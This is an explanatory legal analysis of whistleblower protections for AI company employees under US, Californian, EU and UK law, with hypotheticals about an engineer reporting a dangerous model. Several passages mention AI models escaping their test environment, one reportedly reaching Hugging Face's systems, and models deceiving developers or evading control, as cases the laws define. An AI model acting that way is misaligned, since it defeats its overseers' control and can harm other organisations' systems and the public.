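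A company might also sue an employee for revealing trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter protects her from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects her if she includes the secret in a court filing under seal. These protections cover contractors and consultants as well as employees.

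Employers must mention this immunity in any contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who did not receive the notice.

The immunity does not stop a company from firing the employee. It also does not excuse someone who obtained the material illegally, for example by breaking into a server. Because it refers only to trade-secret law, a company might still try to sue for breach of an NDA. A court could well refuse to enforce the NDA against a confidential report of a crime, but the employee might have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

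### California law

Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, employers may not adopt or enforce any rule that prevents employees from reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate it, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026). They also may not retaliate against someone who makes such a report. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* adds that the ban on retaliation protects an employee who has not made a report but who the employer suspects may make one.

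California's whistleblower law is probably the most useful general law for most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. It applies to private companies and protects employees who report violations of any state or federal statute, including AI laws such as SB 53. Shouse Law puts the civil fine at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is less than two weeks' pay for someone earning $300,000 a year, but the employee can also sue for their losses.

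The section has an exception for trade secrets, as Legalfina's *Section § 1101* notes, so an engineer whose report contained them might also need the federal immunity. It also covers unsafe working conditions, according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for staff at a California state university. But that part concerns employees' safety, and a model that endangers the public may pose no particular danger to the people who work on it.

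### The labour board and severance terms

In *McLaren Macomb*, the 2023 hospital case, the National Labor Relations Board applied employees' right to act together over working conditions to severance agreements. Employees who are not supervisors have this right whether or not they belong to a union. Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that an employer breaks the law by offering such an employee overly broad non-disparagement or confidentiality terms, even if she never signs and the employer never enforces them.

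OpenAI's old General Release may well have broken this rule when offered to an ordinary researcher. A researcher who managed a team might have counted as a supervisor and so had no protection. The right concerns working conditions, so staff could complain together that the safety team had too few people to do its work, but they would find it harder to argue that a model's danger to the public was a condition of their employment.

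The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) may soon abandon its *McLaren Macomb* ruling. It applied the ruling again in April 2026, but only because it lacked the three votes it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026). A month later, an administrative judge relied on the ruling to reject Detrex's severance terms, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports.

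The Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the National Labor Relations Board in August, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. That month the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* among the precedents she wanted to overturn. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) notes that she had already asked the board to do so in a case called *Valley Radiology*. In September the new majority reversed its first precedent, on discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The board does not appear to have overruled *McLaren Macomb* yet, but companies drafting severance terms now have good reason to expect that it will.

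### An engineer with a lawful but dangerous model

An engineer at a California AI company believes its new model can escape from its test environment, as an OpenAI model did when it reached Hugging Face's systems. The company plans to release the model anyway, and no law forbids the release. Her manager disagrees about the risk. She is thinking of telling the SEC, another federal agency, an outside evaluator or a reporter.

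Dodd-Frank's protection for an employee who reports a dangerous model to the SEC depends on what the company told investors, not on how dangerous the model is. If the company told them nothing false, her report does not concern a securities violation, and Dodd-Frank does not protect it. If the company told them that it never releases a model that has failed a containment test, and this model failed one, Dodd-Frank protects her once she reports to the SEC, whether or not the company has listed its shares.

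According to Whistleblower Network News, Kohn advises AI employees to report safety concerns anonymously to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Anonymity would help the engineer even if the law didn't protect them, because a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify. But if only five people had seen the test results, the company might guess who sent them.

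She might prefer to report to the Department of Homeland Security because she fears the model will attack other companies' networks. If her company has deceived investors, California law protects this report, and so does Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is publicly traded. Dodd-Frank protects her only if she has also reported to the SEC. If the company has deceived nobody, none of these laws is likely to protect her. She also loses the trade-secret immunity because she is not reporting a suspected violation of law, so the company could sue her over technical details she gave the government in confidence.

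She could argue that a model's escape would be illegal because federal law prohibits breaking into computers. But that law mainly punishes intentional access, and a company that carelessly failed to contain a model probably did not intend the break-in. Her argument would be stronger if managers knew the model was likely to attack other systems and released it anyway.

An outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, may be better than most agencies at judging whether she is right. But an evaluator is not part of the government, so these laws generally would not protect her report to it, even if the report exposed a fraud. If her employer was a listed company and had hired the evaluator, she could try to argue that the evaluator was working for the company with authority to investigate misconduct, which would make it a valid recipient under Sarbanes-Oxley. A firm hired only to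 measure a model's abilities probably lacks that authority.

Talking to a reporter is riskier still. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its Sarbanes-Oxley compliance. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), they argued that a newspaper story could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media. The auditors had at least raised a subject that the law covers, unlike the engineer with a lawful model.

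She would have more protection in New York. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Its law also covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. If she reasonably believed that the model posed such a danger, she would be protected in telling her supervisor or a government body, but she would still have no similar protection for telling the evaluator or the reporter.

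### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns." They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one used to work there. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests they feared the company's reaction even after it had promised not to enforce most of its non-disparagement clauses.

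The letter asked AI companies, rather than Congress, to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
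3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the first principle, Kokotajlo would not have had to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI. The second would let the engineer take her concern to an expert evaluator without giving her name. Neither principle requires a company to let anyone publish its secrets.

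The fourth principle is more controversial. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. But they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public until their company created such a process.

It is hard to decide when a process has failed. If the board studies the engineer's report, consults experts and decides the risk is acceptable, the company will think the process worked, but she may think it failed because the release went ahead. The principles do not specify who should settle this, and they do not include the reasonable-belief requirement that whistleblower laws usually have.

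Publication is also irreversible, and one person can do it alone. If 100 people know a secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 63%. A regulator or independent organisation can check a mistaken report before it does much harm, but nobody can withdraw the details of an unfixed vulnerability once they are online.

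The principle could make safety work harder. Managers who expect safety researchers to publish internal disagreements may stop inviting them to meetings or showing them early test results. The researchers would then know less about the risks they are supposed to find. But a manager who hides test results from the safety team is already a problem, and a company might take an internal warning more seriously if it could become public.

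These objections apply most strongly to publishing technical details and much less to telling the public that a danger exists. The engineer could tell a reporter that the model had escaped during testing without explaining how it got out. An ordinary NDA would forbid disclosing either the escape or the method, and the fourth principle would protect disclosing both once other processes had failed. A narrower principle could protect only what the public needs to understand the risk, and leave the technical details to regulators and independent experts.

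The principles would also be voluntary. Unless a company had written them into its contracts, it could abandon them, perhaps just as an employee was about to rely on them.

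## Laws written for AI employees

General US whistleblower law gives little protection to an engineer who reports that a model is dangerous but lawful, because most of it covers only reports of legal violations. California has passed a law that goes further for AI employees, Congress is considering several bills, and the European Union applies its general whistleblower rules to AI. These laws and bills differ most in how serious a danger must be before an employee is protected for reporting it.

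Suppose the engineer finds that her company's new chatbot gives users expert help in making a toxic gas. From her tests, she estimates that an attacker could seriously injure about 20 people with the gas. Her managers have seen the results, added a filter that she thinks is easy to get round, and scheduled the release. As far as she knows, the release breaks no law.

| | California's SB 53 | Grassley's bill (S. 1792) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
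|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents; other employees if they report a violation | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others |
| What danger they may report | One that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion, in certain ways | A "substantial and specific danger" that the employer has not responded to appropriately | A breach of the AI Act, whatever the number of victims |
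| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague with authority to act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office and sometimes the public |
| Whether a contract can waive the right | No contract may prevent a protected report | No, and no forced arbitration | No, and no forced arbitration |
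| What a worker can win | Damages, legal fees and a court order | Her job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| The danger to 20 people | Probably not protected | Probably protected | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach |

### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. The list is almost certainly longer now.

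The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. The definition of covered employees could include anyone who helps to protect a model's weights from theft, or it might include only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer who tests chatbots for toxic-gas advice is probably covered, but a colleague in sales who sees the same results probably is not.

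SB 53 does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is legally an employee.

Employees outside the covered group can still report violations of law, including violations of SB 53, which made several safety failures illegal. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and may not make materially false statements about such risks. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An accountant who learns that her company hid such an incident can therefore report it, even though she doesn't work on safety.

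The law's ban on restrictive contracts resembles the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a). Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) bars a frontier developer from acting to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company can break this law just by signing such a contract. But "prevents" is narrower than the SEC's "impede", so a clause that only discourages a report, such as a waiver of whistleblower awards, might be lawful in California.

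Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, welcomes the ban because it stops employers from using broad non-disparagement agreements to defeat the law. However, the ban protects only reports to the recipients the law lists. SB 53 would not have freed Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI in a newspaper, since it does not protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

### The 50-person threshold

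A covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025).

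The engineer's chatbot gives a kind of dangerous help that the law covers, but it threatens too few people to meet the law's threshold. Five separate attacks that each injured 20 people would not meet it either, because the threshold applies to each incident separately.

The threshold can also exclude a larger risk while covering a smaller one. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of causing an attack that injures 20 people, and another has a 2% chance of causing one that injures 60. On average, the first would injure 10 people and the second 1.2, yet only the second could qualify as a catastrophic risk.

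She has a reasonable argument for protection. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk passes the threshold, and it may if the same gas could injure 60 people on a crowded train. But she would be relying on a guess about where an attacker might strike, which her employer's lawyers could dispute. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep employees quiet, especially since AI risks are new and hard to quantify.

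Her company's published framework might help her more. If the company promised in it not to release a model with this ability until it had effective safeguards, releasing the model with a weak filter would violate SB 53, and any employee could report that. If the company made no such promise, she would have to rely on the threshold.

### The anonymous channel and the penalties

Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 within the company. The company must send the person who reported monthly updates, and tell its officers and directors about the reports and its responses every quarter. The board therefore has a chance to find out if a manager ignores a warning.

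Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an employee may use the channel only if she believes in good faith that her information shows such a danger or violation. To be protected from retaliation, she must also have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry can therefore use the channel properly and still be lawfully fired if the company identifies her. LawAI points out that the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her, and that this might be easy if few people can use the channel.

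If the company retaliates against an employee for a protected report, she can sue for damages and legal fees. She can also ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and under FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* an appeal does not suspend that order. This could matter a great deal to someone whose equity vests only while she works there. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

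It is less clear what a report would achieve. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

### Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senators Grassley and Coons and four others introduced S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the main sponsor of the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley announced that a coalition of 22 groups had written to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. Congress has not passed either version.

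The bill would cover far more people than SB 53. The U.S. Senate's text would protect current and former paid employees and independent contractors of any business, whether or not it develops AI. For example, a nurse could report a hospital's diagnostic system. The bill's definition of AI systems excludes common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors.

It would protect reports of three things: a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, an AI-related violation of federal law, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. Such chatbots would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but they could be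 a substantial and specific danger to public health.

The engineer could take her test results to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. She would only need to reasonably believe that the company's response was inadequate.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They write that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and that it would make an employee prove both the danger and that the response to it was inadequate. A company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

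They overstate the burden somewhat, because the reasonable-belief standard applies to the whole violation, including the response. But they do not mention another problem with the wording. If the engineer had been the first to discover the danger, her managers would not yet have had a chance to respond, so there would have been no failure for her to report. A company that fired her for that first warning could argue that the bill did not cover the warning. Congress surely does not intend this, and a court might avoid reading the bill that way, but removing those words would remove the doubt.

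### What an employee could win under the bill

An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into arbitration before she sought relief. SB 53 does not ban arbitration, so a California employee who had signed an arbitration agreement might have to argue her case in private.

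An employee would have to complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues describe the time limit as six years, or three from learning the facts, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. She would have 90 days to file the complaint, because the bill follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law. An employee who relied on the six-year figure and waited four months to complain could lose her claim.

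The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to count equity in double back pay, and warn that a remedy covering only 20% to 30% of an employee's losses would be inadequate. They put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. On those figures, doubling only the cash part would replace 86% to 112% of a year's total pay, so 20% to 30% seems too low for an ordinary dismissal. It would be more plausible if the employee also lost vested shares, or if the shares rose sharply after she left.

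### Amendment 6115 and the defence bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill, with nearly the same protections as Grassley's original bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors.

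It is not yet clear whether the amendment is still in the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the House and Senate. None of its nine division headings mentions AI or whistleblowers. Its title on research and testing includes a pilot programme on automated data-security tools for AI systems, but no section on whistleblowers. The amendment could still be in another title or in the "Other Matters" division. Even if it is, employees can't rely on it until the bill becomes law.

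The House had also considered a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Defense Department that would protect people who make reports. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a legal alert, warns that the programme might make contractors more reluctant to show the government unfinished models.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also includes whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger and praise its standard of "substantial and specific" danger, so the House draft might not protect the engineer.

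The draft could even leave some Californian employees worse off if it blocked SB 53's whistleblower provisions and replaced them with something weaker. Whether it would do so depends on how Congress defined which state laws to block. A coalition of whistleblower groups had already written to Congress in December 2025 to support Grassley's bill and oppose blocking state laws. In July 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that members had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

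### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate large AI developers, but neither appears to include employee protections like those in SB 53. Employees in both states have to rely mainly on general whistleblower laws. Those laws protect reports of legal violations, so they could cover an employee who reports a breach of either AI act to the state.

New York's general law would probably protect the engineer too, under its "substantial and specific danger" standard. LawAI notes that this standard can cover serious harm to even one person, and that the law protects contractors. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, though there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

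Illinois has had a similar danger standard in its general law since January 2025, so Sayidali and colleagues are wrong to describe New York as the only exception among the states. In both states, an employee can report a danger to 20 people. California's SB 53 would probably exclude such a danger, even though it was written specifically for AI employees.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive rather than a separate system for whistleblowers. Article 87 has applied the directive to breaches of the act since 2 August 2026. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state puts into its own law.

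The directive covers former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and shareholders, among others. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers this a useful contrast with SB 53 because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and within the directive's scope. If she suffers harm at work after reporting, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

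If the engineer worked in her company's Paris office, she would need to connect the danger to a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with large effects that can spread widely. The company could argue that an attack on 20 people is too small to be systemic. She could reply that anyone with access to the chatbot could repeat the attack, and that the company had seen her results and done little about them. The directive would help her because it covers reasonable suspicions of likely breaches, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

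She could report to her company, to a national authority or directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets people receive updates and answer questions without revealing their identity. For the first eight months, people who used it could not rely on Article 87 for protection against retaliation. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, two of Sayidali's co-authors, advised on the channel.

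The directive is also the only one of these regimes that could protect the engineer if she went to a journalist. She would first have to report to an authority and receive no appropriate action, normally within three months, unless she had reasonable grounds to believe that there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would put her at risk of retaliation or had little prospect of success.

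These rights offer limited protection outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip about a model sold in Europe, but if her employer fires her, she will probably have to rely on American law. The directive does not apply in Britain either, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

### Three gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the bills before Congress. The bills would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but would not forbid the NDA itself. They would cover only people a company pays, and they would not expressly forbid the company from taking back equity.

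For NDAs, Gitau and colleagues propose a rule modelled on Rule 21F-17(a). It would forbid employers to impose or maintain any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report. This is clearer than SB 53's ban because it depends on how an employee would understand the contract, while SB 53's ban depends on whether the contract actually prevents her from reporting.

The lack of protection for unpaid testers affects some of the people most likely to discover a danger. AI companies let outside researchers test their models, sometimes without paying them, and can withdraw that access at any time. Grassley's bill would bar an evaluator's employer from firing her for a protected report, but the AI company could still cut off her whole organisation's access. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.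 Researchers who test public chatbots without an agreement would still have no protection, though companies do need to be able to block users who abuse their systems.

Grassley's bill protects equity somewhat better than Sayidali and colleagues suggest. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, so a former employee would have a good argument if a company excluded her from a tender offer because she had reported the company.

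But banning equity clawbacks as retaliation would not have helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI threatened the equity of everyone who refused to sign its exit papers, whether or not they had reported anything. He had not yet made a protected report, so the threat could not have been retaliation for one. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to ban companies from demanding silence in exchange for vested equity.

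Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliation. They also want to protect employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Grassley's bill does not mention immigration status.

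### The case against broad protection

Grassley's standard, a "substantial and specific danger", is less vague than it looks, because federal employees have had protection under the same phrase for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The engineer has a good case on this test, since she has identified a particular weapon and the release is close. A researcher who feared that some future model might escape human control would have a much weaker case.

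The courts developed that test for government work, though, where there are often records of past accidents. With a new AI model, competent engineers may honestly disagree about whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Employees face the same difficulty under SB 53, because they have to estimate both the probability of an incident and whether it would harm more than 50 people.

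Leaks are a more serious concern. Grassley's bill would let an employee give information to any member of Congress but would not require the member to keep it secret. Kohn's own firm says his confidential letter to the SEC reached the press through a congressional source. If the engineer's test results leaked in a similar way, people could learn from them how to make the gas.

The bill also leaves it unclear how far employees can reveal trade secrets. It protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could argue that handing over its secrets was unlawful. The existing federal immunity would not protect the engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Gantt thinks the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests, but both sides would be safer if Congress extended the immunity to confidential reports of danger and required the recipients to protect what they received.

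Employers might also hesitate to dismiss a poor employee who had recently complained about a software system. The bill covers almost any business that uses AI, including banks and hospitals. Employers would face the same burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley, which would be new for many small firms. Gitau and colleagues would increase that burden by presuming retaliation whenever an employer acted against an employee within 90 days of a report.

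LawAI sees one advantage in SB 53's narrower group of covered employees, since people who work on serious risks are likely to make better-informed reports. That is a reason to limit who can report, but not to require that a danger threaten more than 50 people. If the engineer is wrong about the gas, a regulator that receives her report in confidence loses some time checking it, but if she is right and stays silent because she expects only 20 victims, the regulator may not learn of the danger until after an attack.

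## Whether a clause that is never enforced still silences people

An employee may keep quiet because of a contract that no court would enforce. This is an example of a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty, whether or not anyone would impose it. The SEC penalises companies for clauses that nobody has invoked, but its orders don't measure how many people kept quiet.

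### How the chilling effect works

The argument that unused clauses silence people has three steps:

1. Employees do not know which parts of their contracts are void.
2. Even a small chance of a very large loss deters many of them.
3. Their silence leaves no trace, so nobody finds out what the clause prevented.

Employees may well not know which terms are void. The answer can depend on whom they tell, what they report and how many people might be hurt, and lawyers still disagree about terms such as award waivers. Employers also keep using terms they could not enforce. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) quotes Georgina Calvert-Lee, an employment barrister who still sees "over-reaching NDAs" in British settlement agreements. An employee who finds such a term in a large company's contract will probably assume the company's lawyers checked it.

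The second step depends on how people weigh unlikely losses. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million of vested equity, about what Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign, and thinks she has a 5% chance of losing all of it if she criticises the company. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, before legal costs.

Most people would pay more than $100,000 to avoid that risk, because losing nearly everything hurts more than a simple average suggests. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If the equity is 85% of what she owns, as Kokotajlo estimated for his family, the model gives these results:

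| Her estimate of the chance of losing the equity | Expected loss | The most she would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | About $44,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | About $213,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | About $407,000 |

She bears this cost herself, while her warning mostly benefits other people. She may reasonably decide she can't afford to give the warning, even if it would be worth millions of dollars to the public.

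The percentages in the table are her own estimates. A company that has privately decided never to sue can still deter her, because she doesn't know about that decision and has some reason to think the chance of a lawsuit is above zero. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a memoir about the company, now called Meta, faces a claim of $50,000 for each breach of a non-disparagement agreement. Twenty breaches would cost her $1 million. In the Orwell lecture in London in November 2026, she said that she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Meta disputes both her book and her legal case.

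The third step explains why there is so little evidence. A researcher who decides not to publish an essay rarely announces it, and a regulator looking for people a clause has silenced will mostly find people who were willing to talk.

Employees have many other reasons to keep quiet, which weakens the argument that an unenforced clause silences them. They may like their colleagues, hope to work elsewhere in a small industry or doubt that they are right. An ordinary NDA may also cover the facts they would need to make their case. If those reasons are enough on their own, employees would stay quiet even if the non-disparagement clause were deleted.

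### The contracts at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind employees in London had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees. Both spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Wilkins writes that many staff signed the clause as a condition of getting the job, whereas OpenAI presented its terms to people who were leaving.

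Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had worked at DeepMind since May 2023, most recently on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel, and an April 2026 deal that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. She and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against working with the Pentagon, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). The dispute began when she resigned on 20 October.

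Liguori then criticised Google publicly, although she understood that her contract banned her from doing so for life. After she spoke to the BBC, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. According to Radar Digital, nobody has disclosed how many employees the clause binds.

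No report suggests that Google threatened anyone's vested equity, as OpenAI's old terms did, so the main threat to a former employee who breaks the clause is a lawsuit. In England, a company that sues over a broken contract generally has to prove what the breach cost it, which would be hard for a company worth about $3.5 trillion to do over one engineer's interview. But it could ask the court to order her to stop. She might need a lot of money to defend herself, and the losing side normally pays much of the winner's legal costs.

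Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". A ban on criticism can worry even someone who is willing to resign. The day after she left, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote in a post, reproduced in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety and military uses because of their contracts. Neither he nor the two employees who spoke to the Post could show how common that fear was.

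### Why staff want the old contracts amended

A Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. The company also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns and said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

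Breese describes this as good news for Liguori, and Google does not appear to have sued her. But the assurance covers only people who have left. Current staff can still lose their jobs for criticising the company, and removing only the post-employment part of the clause suggests that new hires will face the same restriction while they work there. Many employers forbid their staff to attack them in public, so this restriction is less unusual than a lifetime ban.

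International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts have not changed. The employees want Google to amend them because an executive's statement may not last as long as a lifetime promise. Someone who leaves in 2035 would have to trust that Google's managers still felt bound by what a predecessor told staff in 2026. If Google sued her, an English court might hold the company to its assurance, especially if she had relied on it, but she would still have to prove what the executive had said and pay a lawyer.

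In the earlier example, an assurance that cut the researcher's estimate from 5% to 1% would reduce her expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. Deleting the clause would remove this part of the risk entirely.

One DeepMind employee told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may not have been why Google wrote the clause, since companies copy old templates and a lawyer may have added the ban without thinking about AI safety. The employee's criticism applies better to Google's decision to keep it. If Google really will never use the clause against former staff, its only remaining effect on them is to deter people who don't know about the assurance or don't trust it.

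Google could release everyone from the restriction with a short letter, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees in May 2024. Amending thousands of contracts might take some administrative work, but employees are unlikely to object.

### What British law already voids

British law makes part of the DeepMind clause unenforceable. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer is void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rule applies to non-disparagement clauses as well as NDAs, even if the contract doesn't mention the rule.

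To be protected, the worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment or danger to anyone's health or safety. Since 6 April 2026 these kinds have expressly included sexual harassment, according to Ashurst's *The Employment Rights Act*. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Gordons LLP (2026) notes that this requirement is still in force.

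The British law is broader than most American whistleblower laws because its health and safety category doesn't require the danger to be illegal and sets no minimum number of victims. If the engineer who feared that a chatbot could help an attacker injure 20 people worked in London, the law would probably protect her report to her manager, whereas SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the same report in California.

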